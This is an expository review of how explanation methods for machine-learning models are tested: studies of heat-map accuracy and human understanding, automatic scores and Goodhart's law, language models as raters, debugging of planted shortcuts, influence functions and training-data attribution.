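Researchers who develop explanation methods usually try to improve their methods' scores on automated accuracy tests, and assume that people will then understand the model better. Colin and colleagues tested this assumption in 2022. Their participants studied images shown with heat maps and the model's outputs, then used heat maps to predict the outputs for new images. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between a method's accuracy scores and how well people predicted, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues,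 2026). On some sets of images, people tended to do worse with the more accurate explanations.

A later review of experiments with heat maps on images, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), similarly concluded that the AI's predictive accuracy strongly affected the outcomes, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

However, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because heat maps from different methods also differ in appearance and complexity. An accurate method may have done badly because its maps were hard to read. Other researchers controlled accuracy, but compared correct explanations only with clearly wrong ones. They also measured how well people and the AI did the task together, which depends on trust as well as understanding.

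#### The design

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the data and the classifier. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random. They had added a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random position in each curve, and the supposed AI classified the curve by this feature alone. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

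A heat map marked where the feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve there and work out the rule. For three of the four groups, Baer and colleagues moved the marked region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the real feature. The heat maps otherwise looked the same in every group.

For practice, each participant predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves and saw its classification after each prediction. They then predicted its classifications of 20 more curves without feedback. Someone who guessed would get about half right.

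| Accuracy of the explanation (overlap) | Same overlap as IoU | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.38 | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The IoU column gives the overlap as an intersection-over-union score, which is common in image tests. The scores are for the regions before Baer and colleagues added noise to make the heat maps look realistic.

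#### How much accuracy mattered

Compared with fully accurate explanations, those with 70% accuracy lowered the share of correct predictions by 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and those with 55% accuracy lowered it by 16.5 points (9.0 to 24.0). Both results are clear evidence that accuracy can affect understanding.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 85% group scored 6.6 points lower, but the confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Baer and colleagues had chosen 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as the smallest loss that would matter. They could not rule out a loss of that size, but they also could not rule out that there was no loss. This is unfortunate for developers because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much.

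Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the 70% and 55% groups, and suggest that below some threshold between 100% and 70%, further inaccuracy does no more harm. But the 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing, so the 55% group had almost no room to do worse. The estimated falls from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit these results just as well as a threshold.

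Participants also varied widely, which the averages don't show. With fully accurate explanations, fewer than half the participants (23 of 51) got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many of the others stayed near 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 75% right. Inaccurate explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

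#### Good predictions with the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who had predicted at least 80% correctly with fully accurate explanations, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers included the general trend of the curve and the position of the highlighted area.

These nine people may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, which is plausible for abstract curves. They may also have learned to use the heat map without correctly understanding the AI's rule. One written answer isn't enough to tell which happened. The difference would matter to someone who has to explain a decision to a customer, because good forward simulation doesn't guarantee that they can say what the model did.

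In the 85% group, 17 people described the right rule, but only 8 of them got at least 80% of their predictions right. Across all groups, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve beneath it, so some participants may not have understood what the colours were for.

#### How well people judged their own understanding

In the fully accurate group, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group, 40% agreed, and in the 55% group, 37% did, even though both groups performed close to chance.

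The correlation between people's ratings of the explanations and their share of correct predictions averaged at most 0.24. It was between 0.28 and 0.43, depending on the question, when the explanations were fully accurate, but mostly near zero in the other groups. Ratings were therefore the weakest indicator of understanding when the explanations were inaccurate. Users normally can't tell how accurate an explanation is, so in practice a high rating is weak evidence that they understand the model.

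The experiment's careful design limits what it can show. It used no real AI or explanation method, and the supposed AI was always right, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. An accurate explanation of a real model might instead reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. Every group also saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether the less accurate heat maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

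### Different tasks need different properties

Baer and colleagues varied one property for one task, while Nofshin and colleagues compared several because they hold that the best explanation depends on what the reader has to decide. A compliance officer checking whether a model used an applicant's gender needs to see even a small effect, but an applicant who wants to know what to change may be better served by the few largest factors.

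The researchers created four kinds of feature attribution. One was as accurate as possible, and the others were as accurate as possible while being short, consistent (the same for every case), or both. The researchers then simulated the experiment with a program in place of the participants, used the results to predict which explanations would help people most, and tested these predictions on real people.

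The study presented the models as decisions about the health of imaginary aliens, and the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", to prevent participants from using prior knowledge. Participants learned from 10 examples and then answered 30 questions.

| Task | Best explanations in the simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | most accurate | most accurate ones were better than all three others |
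| Say whether a risk score would rise or fall after a change | consistent | consistent ones were better than short ones, but not clearly better than the most accurate |
| Predict whether an alien is healthy | most accurate, or short | most accurate ones were better than those both short and consistent |
| Make the same prediction under time pressure | short | no significant differences |

The first result occurred because the forbidden trait often had only a small effect on the decision. The most accurate explanations showed this effect as a small number. The short explanations could leave the trait out, and participants would then conclude that the doctor had not used it.

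The second result arose because the model in this task had an overall trend with small ups and downs around it. The most accurate explanations described the slope at the point in question, which might be a brief dip in a rising trend. The consistent explanations described the trend itself, which helped participants more because they had to predict the effect of a larger change. The most accurate explanations were the most accurate only for behaviour close to the case, and the same limitation made the gradient miss applicant 1's second reason for refusal.

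The consistent explanations also helped in an unexpected way. Because they never changed, some participants stopped reading them and worked out from the examples how each measurement affected the risk. These participants did well, but that is poor evidence that they understood the explanation.

The simulation predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Seven of them appeared when all participants were included, and none appeared in the opposite direction. When Nofshin and colleagues looked only at the better-performing half of each group, 13 of the 17 appeared. Under time pressure, for example, this half did better with short explanations than with the most accurate ones. An explanation's size may matter mainly when people are in a hurry, which might explain why earlier studies disagree about whether short explanations help people predict a model.

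The evidence for this is weak. The groups had a median of only 10 people, so the experiment could easily miss real differences. Selecting the better half of each group also removes people who never worked out how to use their explanation, and a test of comprehensibility should count those failures. The simulated participant had answered many of the test questions correctly with the predicted best explanation and wrongly with the others, so differences on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. The forbidden-trait result is the most convincing because it held against all three alternatives without excluding any participants.

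### Automatic scores and human ratings

Experiments like these are expensive, so developers often rely on automatic scores. Schuff and colleagues examined how well such scores match people's opinions of explanations in HotpotQA, a public contest for programs that answer questions from Wikipedia articles. Each program gives an answer and explains it by selecting the sentences that support it. The contest compares the answer and the selected sentences with those that people marked as correct, and combines the results into a single score called joint-F1.

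For the explanations, this score measures plausibility, not accuracy.

Schuff and colleagues took 10 programs from the contest and built five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences as explanations. They recruited 75 people online, five for each program, and each person rated 25 answers. The researchers asked, among other things, whether the explanation helped people decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the program had reached it.

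Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The answer scores fairly closely matched people's judgments of whether the answers were correct, but no explanation score corresponded clearly to any single human rating. This agrees with earlier work that Schuff and colleagues cite. For written explanations of answers about images, the best of 10 automatic scores had an average correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings.

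Each program had five raters, so the weak correlation is probably partly due to noise. The ratings were also opinions, which Baer and colleagues found to be a poor guide to understanding. The study therefore shows that joint-F1 is a poor substitute for asking people, but it does not show whether a higher score would help people perform better.

#### What happens when developers optimise a score

Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlations for programs submitted within the same 12-month period. As the contest went on, the correlation between joint-F1 and human ratings fell from moderately positive to low and even negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

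This explanation is plausible, but 10 programs spread over several periods are too few to establish it. The correlation would also fall if later programs were more alike in quality, because small differences are harder for raters to notice.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives stronger evidence that developers can exploit a score. The paper targets comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's confidence when the rationale is removed. A text without its rationale looks different from an ordinary text, so a program can recognise it. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answer and 90% confident without the rationale, which gives a comprehensiveness score of 0.05. A developer could add a program that detects when the rationale is missing and lowers the confidence to zero. The score would rise to 0.95, although the model would give the same answers and rationales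 on every ordinary text.

Few developers would do this on purpose, but it shows that a score can improve without the explanation getting better. Developers who use an automatic score to improve a system should therefore check from time to time that it still correlates with new human results.

### Can a language model replace the participants?

A newer way to save money is to have a language model rate the explanations. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *XAI-ARENA* with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave it an explanation and a description of the data, the type of predictive model and the explanation method. They told it to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. It rated the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how much the explanation would help someone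 act.

The full experiment produced 17,252 sets of ratings, covering five explanation methods and four types of predictive model. No method was best on every quality. SHAP was rated highest for faithfulness, and the counterfactual method DiCE was rated highest for clarity and for helping people act. Ratings were generally lowest when GPT-5.4 answered as an end user.

#### How closely the ratings matched

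The comparison with people was much smaller. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 participants to rate six explanations of a single prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave the company. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings.

Across these pairs, the Spearman correlation between the human and GPT-5.4 ratings was 0.693. GPT-5.4's ratings differed from the human ones by 0.87 points on average, and were 0.26 points higher overall.

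That correlation may be high partly because it mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. For example, if people and GPT-5.4 both rate all explanations high for clarity and low for helping someone act, their ratings will correlate strongly even when they disagree about which explanation is clearest. A developer choosing between explanations needs to know whether people and GPT-5.4 agree within each quality.

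The results varied widely by quality. The correlation was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for helping someone act, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations almost in reverse. But each figure comes from only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory, and the data are too limited to show which qualities GPT-5.4 judges reliably.

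The comparison also averaged the ratings from all four roles, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 in the role of an end user rates explanations the way real end users do.

#### Ratings of accuracy

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings need particular caution because it could not run the predictive model, and so could not check whether an explanation reflected what the model did. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with scores on a deletion test, where higher is better, but of up to 0.75 with measures of how stable the attributions were when the input changed slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the strong correlation may partly be because SHAP did better than LIME on both the ratings and the stability measures.

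GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.2 points higher than LIME for faithfulness on the seven-point scale. Since the instructions named the method, the ratings may reflect what it had learned about the two methods' reputations. Hiding the names would be an easy way to check. Agreement with human raters wouldn't show that the ratings measure faithfulness, because neither GPT-5.4 nor the human raters could run the predictive model.

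#### Rating an explanation or using it

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen large numbers of explanations and choose which ones to test with people, rather than to replace human participants. Their evidence supports using the models to find broad patterns, but it isn't strong enough to justify rejecting an explanation because a model gave it a low rating. Even model ratings that matched human ratings perfectly would only measure what people *think* of an explanation, and people can be wrong about how well they understand it.

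A program that has to *use* the explanation comes closer to testing comprehensibility. Nofshin and colleagues simulated a participant with a small decision tree, which learned from 10 examples to answer the same questions as the real participants. If such a program can't do the task with a certain explanation, the explanation may lack the necessary information, which is useful to know before paying for an experiment. But the program doesn't have to learn what an attribution is, as people do. Only 156 of the 287 people Nofshin and colleagues recruited passed the initial questions about how to read the explanations.

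## Trials of using explanations to find and fix faults

Trials of traceability examine what happens after someone reads the explanation. The measures depend on whether the explanation leads to input features or to training examples:

| Question | Tracing to input features | Tracing to training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation reveal the fault? | share of planted shortcuts found, and number of false alarms | share of planted or mislabelled examples near the top of the ranking |
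| Is it right about the effect? | change in the output when someone adds or removes the suspected feature | match between the predicted and actual effect of removing examples and retraining |
| Does the model improve? | predictive accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer goes with the right answer | predictive accuracy after someone corrects or removes the examples |

Developers usually test a model on data from the same collection as the training data, which can hide a successful repair. If the word "portable" appears mainly on the X-rays of sick patients in that collection, a network that relies on the word will do well on the test, and removing the shortcut may lower its score. The improvement will show only on X-rays where the word and the illness are unrelated.

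### Shortcuts that nobody had noticed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known discovery of this kind. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. The paper compares two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model based on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs.

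Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explained the outputs by passing each one back through the model and dividing it among the inputs of each layer, until every pixel had a share. The heat map of these shares marked the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher-vector model it marked the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The tags had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one.

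The researchers then tested this diagnosis. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" output but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are stronger evidence than the heat map alone because they show that the tag could change the decision.

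Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect each group. For the Fisher-vector model's horse photographs, the heat maps fell into four groups, which highlighted horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, source tags in upright pictures, and source tags in wide pictures. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the mostly plain blue padding that made their photographs square.

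Whether an explanation method finds a fault can depend on which cases are inspected. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) makes this point about debugging trials in general. But finding some faults doesn't show how many others the method missed. To measure that, researchers need to plant the faults themselves.

### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut in a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When the network was then shown backgrounds with no animal, it chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

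The researchers tested 15 attribution methods by comparing each heat map with a reference that marked only the background. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. A second reference was less independent, because it used each method's own heat map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the second reference and 0.075 on the first.

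Most methods therefore highlighted the background, but people didn't reliably act on it. In one study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. Across three attribution methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model with the background shortcut and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants said the heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the faulty model.

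#### Wrong labels

The researchers planted a different fault by swapping the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared two heat maps of the same image, one from a model that had learned its correct label and one from a model that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heat maps would give a developer little reason to suspect the label. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

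A heat map can correctly mark the dog in a photograph mislabelled "bird", because the fault is in the label, not the pixels. Finding that fault requires an explanation that leads to the training examples.

#### Shortcuts the user doesn't suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the developer doesn't know what to look for, as the researchers did in the bird experiment. Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

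They checked each model before testing any explanations. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the planted class, and as normal if this happened to fewer than 10%. The results for hand X-rays with the tag were:

| Similarity (0 to 1) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image: heat map and the tag alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
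| Normal model, tagged image: heat map and the tag alone (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: heat maps from the faulty and normal models (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that alters how the calculation passes back through the network. It did best when the tag was present and the model relied on it. But all four methods also marked the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a developer might try to fix a shortcut that isn't there. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blur, which has no visible outline for a heat map to mark.

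The last row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations would not alert this developer to the fault. That follows from the similarity of 0.75 for Guided Backprop, but less clearly for the other three methods, because 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The faulty model's heat maps looked different from a normal model's, but a developer would normally have no fault-free model for comparison. Two normal models might also produce different heat maps, and a heat map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

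*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes up the same problem with another way of comparing methods. It concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts.

The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. They rated models from 1 (definitely not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend), with these median results:

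| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "tag". People rejected the faulty model only when they used TCAV and had been told what to look for. When they had not been told, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3, so these methods may have made people less confident without convincing them that anything was wrong.

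These results seem to conflict with the discovery of the source tags, which nobody had suspected. One important difference is that Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at photographs that contained the tags. A developer who inspects heat maps from the whole training set has a chance of seeing a visible shortcut, but not if the inspection covers only images without it. Because of the false alarms, the developer should then test whether removing or adding the suspected feature changes the output. Both this test and the query method that Bilodeau and colleagues proposed require the developer to have a particular feature in mind.

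### Measuring the repaired model

Finding a shortcut is useful only if someone can act on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found shortcuts in unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels, and then repaired the models. Developers often build many programs on one such model, and these can all inherit its shortcuts.

One of their models, PubMedCLIP, had learned from a large collection of medical images. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in X-rays from two sources with a predictive accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. On the more varied source alone, the accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had writing on them. The researchers could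 see this without knowing which source each X-ray came from.

They found a similar fault in CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. The model relied partly on a logo to recognise garbage trucks. To repair the fault, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text.

They also studied two models that detect manufacturing defects, D2Neighbors and PatchCore. Explanations of D2Neighbors showed that it relied on very fine detail in the image background. Changing to better resizing software, which smooths away such detail, raised the share of defects it missed from 4% to 26%. They fixed the fault by blurring every image before passing it to the model.

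| Model (measure) | Before repair: original data | Before repair: changed data | After repair: original data | After repair: changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck (predictive accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In the changed data, either every truck photograph had a logo or the images were resized with the new software. F1 combines the share of defects the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

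These are large improvements, and none of them reduced performance on the original data. However, Kauffmann and colleagues chose the changes to the data to expose the faults they had diagnosed. Blurring is also almost certain to help with software that smooths images, since it removes the same fine detail beforehand. The results show that the repairs fixed these faults, but the models may have others. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) extends this kind of work to real clinical data. It reports using explanations to find and reduce shortcuts on four medical datasets, in both older networks and newer vision transformers.

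A repair trial can also measure how much a model still relies on a shortcut. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) did this with a small patch that misled an image classifier. Adding the patch to 9,000 test images changed 33.5% of the faulty model's predictions, but only 1.2% of the predictions of a model trained on clean data. Further training on counterexamples to the shortcut reduced the faulty model's figure to about 10%, and its predictive accuracy on the affected class rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The trial included control models given the same number of random images, or of similar images without the patch. Such controls matter because extra training can improve a model even if the diagnosis was wrong. The researchers knew about the patch from the start, so the experiment tests how well the shortcut can be corrected, not whether it can be discovered.

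#### Correcting the heat map or correcting the data

Some developers use explanations to repair a model. They mark the part of each image that should matter, then train the model until its heat map falls on that part. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this training improves the model's behaviour as well as its heat maps.

They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, and a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then compared two main ways of correcting the model. One penalised heat maps that marked anything outside the clothing. The other added training images that showed only the clothing, with no penalty on the heat maps.

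The heat-map penalties increased the average share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised predictive accuracy by at most 1.6 points on test images where the shortcut was random. Training on the clothing alone raised it by up to 4.8 points. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each correction using the same test they report.

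They also showed each network images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone made the networks rely more on the clothing and less on the corner square or the background. It worked less well for the colour cast, since cutting out the clothing leaves the cast on it.

One case combined all the corrections for the strongest corner-square shortcut. The network became better at recognising clothing and relied less on the square, and its heat maps highlighted the clothing more. But the heat maps became less accurate on a test that removes features in order of importance. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat maps changed more than the model did, and so understated how much it still relied on the square.

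A developer who judged this repair by the heat maps would overestimate how well it worked. The accuracy score would also mislead, because the original model's heat maps could score well by correctly marking the shortcut. The tests with only the clothing or only the square are better evidence because they measure what the repair was meant to change.

### Influence functions

The direct way to find which training examples caused a model to learn a shortcut is to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and compare the results. A million examples would require a million training runs.

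Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics that avoids the retraining. Training chooses the model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is on an example. The estimate has four steps:

1. Give one training example, z, slightly more weight in that average.
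2. Calculate how the best parameters would shift in response. Per unit of extra weight, the shift is −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian, explained below.
3. Multiply this shift by the gradient of the loss on the case to be explained. The result, −∇L(case)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), is the influence of z on that case.
4. Multiply by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, because removing an example is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n.

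A positive final number means that the model would do worse on the case without z.

The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move away from their best values. If the loss rises sharply in some direction, z can shift the parameters only a little that way, because a larger shift would fit the other examples much worse. For example, if a lender's past applicants have widely varying debts, one more applicant will hardly change the weight on debt. But if almost all of them have the same number of missed payments, a single unusual applicant could change the weight on missed payments a lot.

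The calculation is easy to check with a simple model. A lender has ten past borrowers, three of whom defaulted, and predicts the same risk for everyone. With a loss of ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the best prediction is the average, 0.3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for a borrower who defaulted is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Extra weight on that borrower therefore raises the prediction at a rate of 0.7, and removing the borrower should lower it by 0.7/10 = 0.07. The actual average of the other nine is 0.222, a fall of 0.078, so the estimate is close.

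The estimate is less accurate for groups of examples. Adding up the estimates for all three defaults predicts that the average will fall by 0.21, but removing them lowers it from 0.3 to 0. This weakness matters for shortcuts because a model usually learns them from many examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a further term to the estimate to correct this. For linear models, the added term improved the correlation with the true effects of removing groups.

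#### Making the calculation affordable

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so inverting it is infeasible. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹∇L(case) by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by lists of numbers. Software can do each multiplication without writing out the Hessian, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. They do this approximation once for the case to be explained, then combine the result with the gradient of each training example.

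They also approximate the Hessian from randomly chosen examples. In one experiment with 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten rounds of 5,000 random picks were enough for accurate estimates.

One test checked estimates of how much removing a training image would change a model's loss on a digit it had misclassified. Images were removed one at a time, and the model was retrained after each removal to measure the actual change. For a logistic regression, the estimates closely matched the actual changes for the 500 most influential images.

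The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks. Koh and Liang therefore approximate the loss near the point where training stopped. They checked this approximation on a small network, using its 100 most influential images, but continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. This is a reasonable test, but a developer who removes bad data and retrains from scratch may get a different result.

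Measuring the influence of training examples can reveal effects that a search for similar cases would miss. In a model that distinguished ones from sevens, some training images of sevens made the model *less* likely to classify another seven correctly, because it treated the two images as very different. A list of the most similar sevens would have presented all of them as support for the right answer.

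### Making the traced examples the basis of the decision

Influence functions estimate which training examples affected a model's decision. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) instead change how the model decides, so that its decisions are based directly on training examples. They train a neural network as usual, then feed its internal numerical representation of each text to a simple classifier. One version of the classifier chooses the most common label among the training texts most similar to the input. The other two do the same with the training texts at the end of the same decision-tree branch or in the same cluster.

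If the explanation shows all the voters, it is completely accurate for the new classifier. It doesn't explain the original network, which may give a different answer. It also doesn't explain why the network represented two texts as similar.

The loss in predictive accuracy was small. Su and colleagues tested three language models on toxic statements and on pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict each other. In 17 of the 18 combinations, predictive accuracy changed by less than 1%, sometimes for the better, and in the other it fell by 2.8%. But overall accuracy can hide more important errors. With one language model, the decision tree's predictive accuracy hardly changed, while the share of toxic statements it caught fell by almost 12%.

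They then looked for training texts whose removal would reverse a decision. This table shows how often each method found such a set, and its median size:

| Method | Toxic statements: found | Toxic statements: size | Sentence pairs: found | Sentence pairs: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
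| Earlier method based on influence | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |

The comparison gives the new classifiers an advantage. Their search removes texts and retrains the simple classifier until the decision changes, so removing any set it returns always changes the decision. The earlier method predicts the effect of removing texts without retraining to check it. Its designers also intended it for decisions with two possible answers, but the sentence pairs have three.

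Finding such a set also doesn't repair the model. A developer can inspect 50 training texts but not 6,377, which is over nine-tenths of the training set for toxic statements. A reversed decision may still be wrong. The removed texts also still influence the network's internal representations, which were not retrained. If training on mislabelled texts had made the network confuse two kinds of statement, removing those texts' votes would not correct the confusion.

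### Tracing what a language model writes

The cost of retraining becomes a serious obstacle for language models, and researchers use several methods to check their estimates of training data's influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ones. The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the estimates predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. *Fact tracing* tests whether a method ranks training texts known to support a fact at the top.

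Fact tracing takes less computation, but a method can score well on it by finding texts that state a fact, even if those texts had little influence on the model. Suppose a model writes that Paris is the capital of France. A simple word search will find a text that states this, but the model may have learned the fact from thousands of others, so removing that text might have no effect.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 training examples that each method ranked highest, trained a new model from scratch and measured how much harder the original output became to predict. Removing the examples chosen by the proposed method made the output harder to predict than removing those chosen by a word search or by two other methods. This is the right kind of evidence for causal influence, but it covers only four test outputs.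 The removed examples also made up at most 0.6% of the training set, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour that a model learns from data spread widely through its training.

Removing only the top-ranked examples also leaves the rest of the ranking untested. *LoRIF* (2026) instead picks 50 training examples at random before calculating any influence, then compares the predicted effect of removing each one with the actual effect. Chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of removing one example, so the paper keeps the starting parameters and data order the same within each comparison and repeats the whole procedure with 50 random seeds. This takes 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs for only 1,024 training sequences, so nobody can check a large commercial model this way.

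*Prototype Language Models* (2026) takes an approach closer to *Wrapper Boxes*. Its models make predictions through a small number of active prototypes, and the attribution identifies training examples that share prototypes with the output. Developers can change a prototype and see the effect without retraining. *Prototype Language Models* argues that retraining is not the only standard for judging an explanation of one trained model, but also calls for more retraining studies. Both positions are reasonable, because changing prototypes tests how the present model produced a sentence, while retraining tests how the next model will behave if some data is deleted.

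### When diagnosis and repair come apart

An accurate explanation may not lead to a usable repair. A hospital that learns its network relies on the word "portable" can cover the word, but the network may then recognise images from portable machines in some other way. A lender that bought its model may not have access to the training data. In the clothing experiment, the researchers knew what was wrong with the tinted images, but cutting out the background could not remove the tint.

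*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) expresses this limit in a simple mathematical model of programs that revise themselves after a failure. A share π₀ of failures has causes that the available edits cannot affect. As π₀ approaches 1, the edits stop being directed at the causes of failure, however accurate the diagnosis is.

A repair can also succeed after a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example, a clerk copied missed payments from another customer's file into the applicant's record. A developer who reads "debt" as the reason for the refusal might reload the whole record to correct the debt score. This would also correct the missed payments, and the explanation would be credited with the repair.

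Something similar happened in *From Attribution to Action* (2026), where participants corrected an image model by strengthening or weakening its internal components. In one task, text in the picture had caused a wrong prediction. One participant corrected it by trial and error on the fourth attempt, without identifying either the problem or the component responsible.

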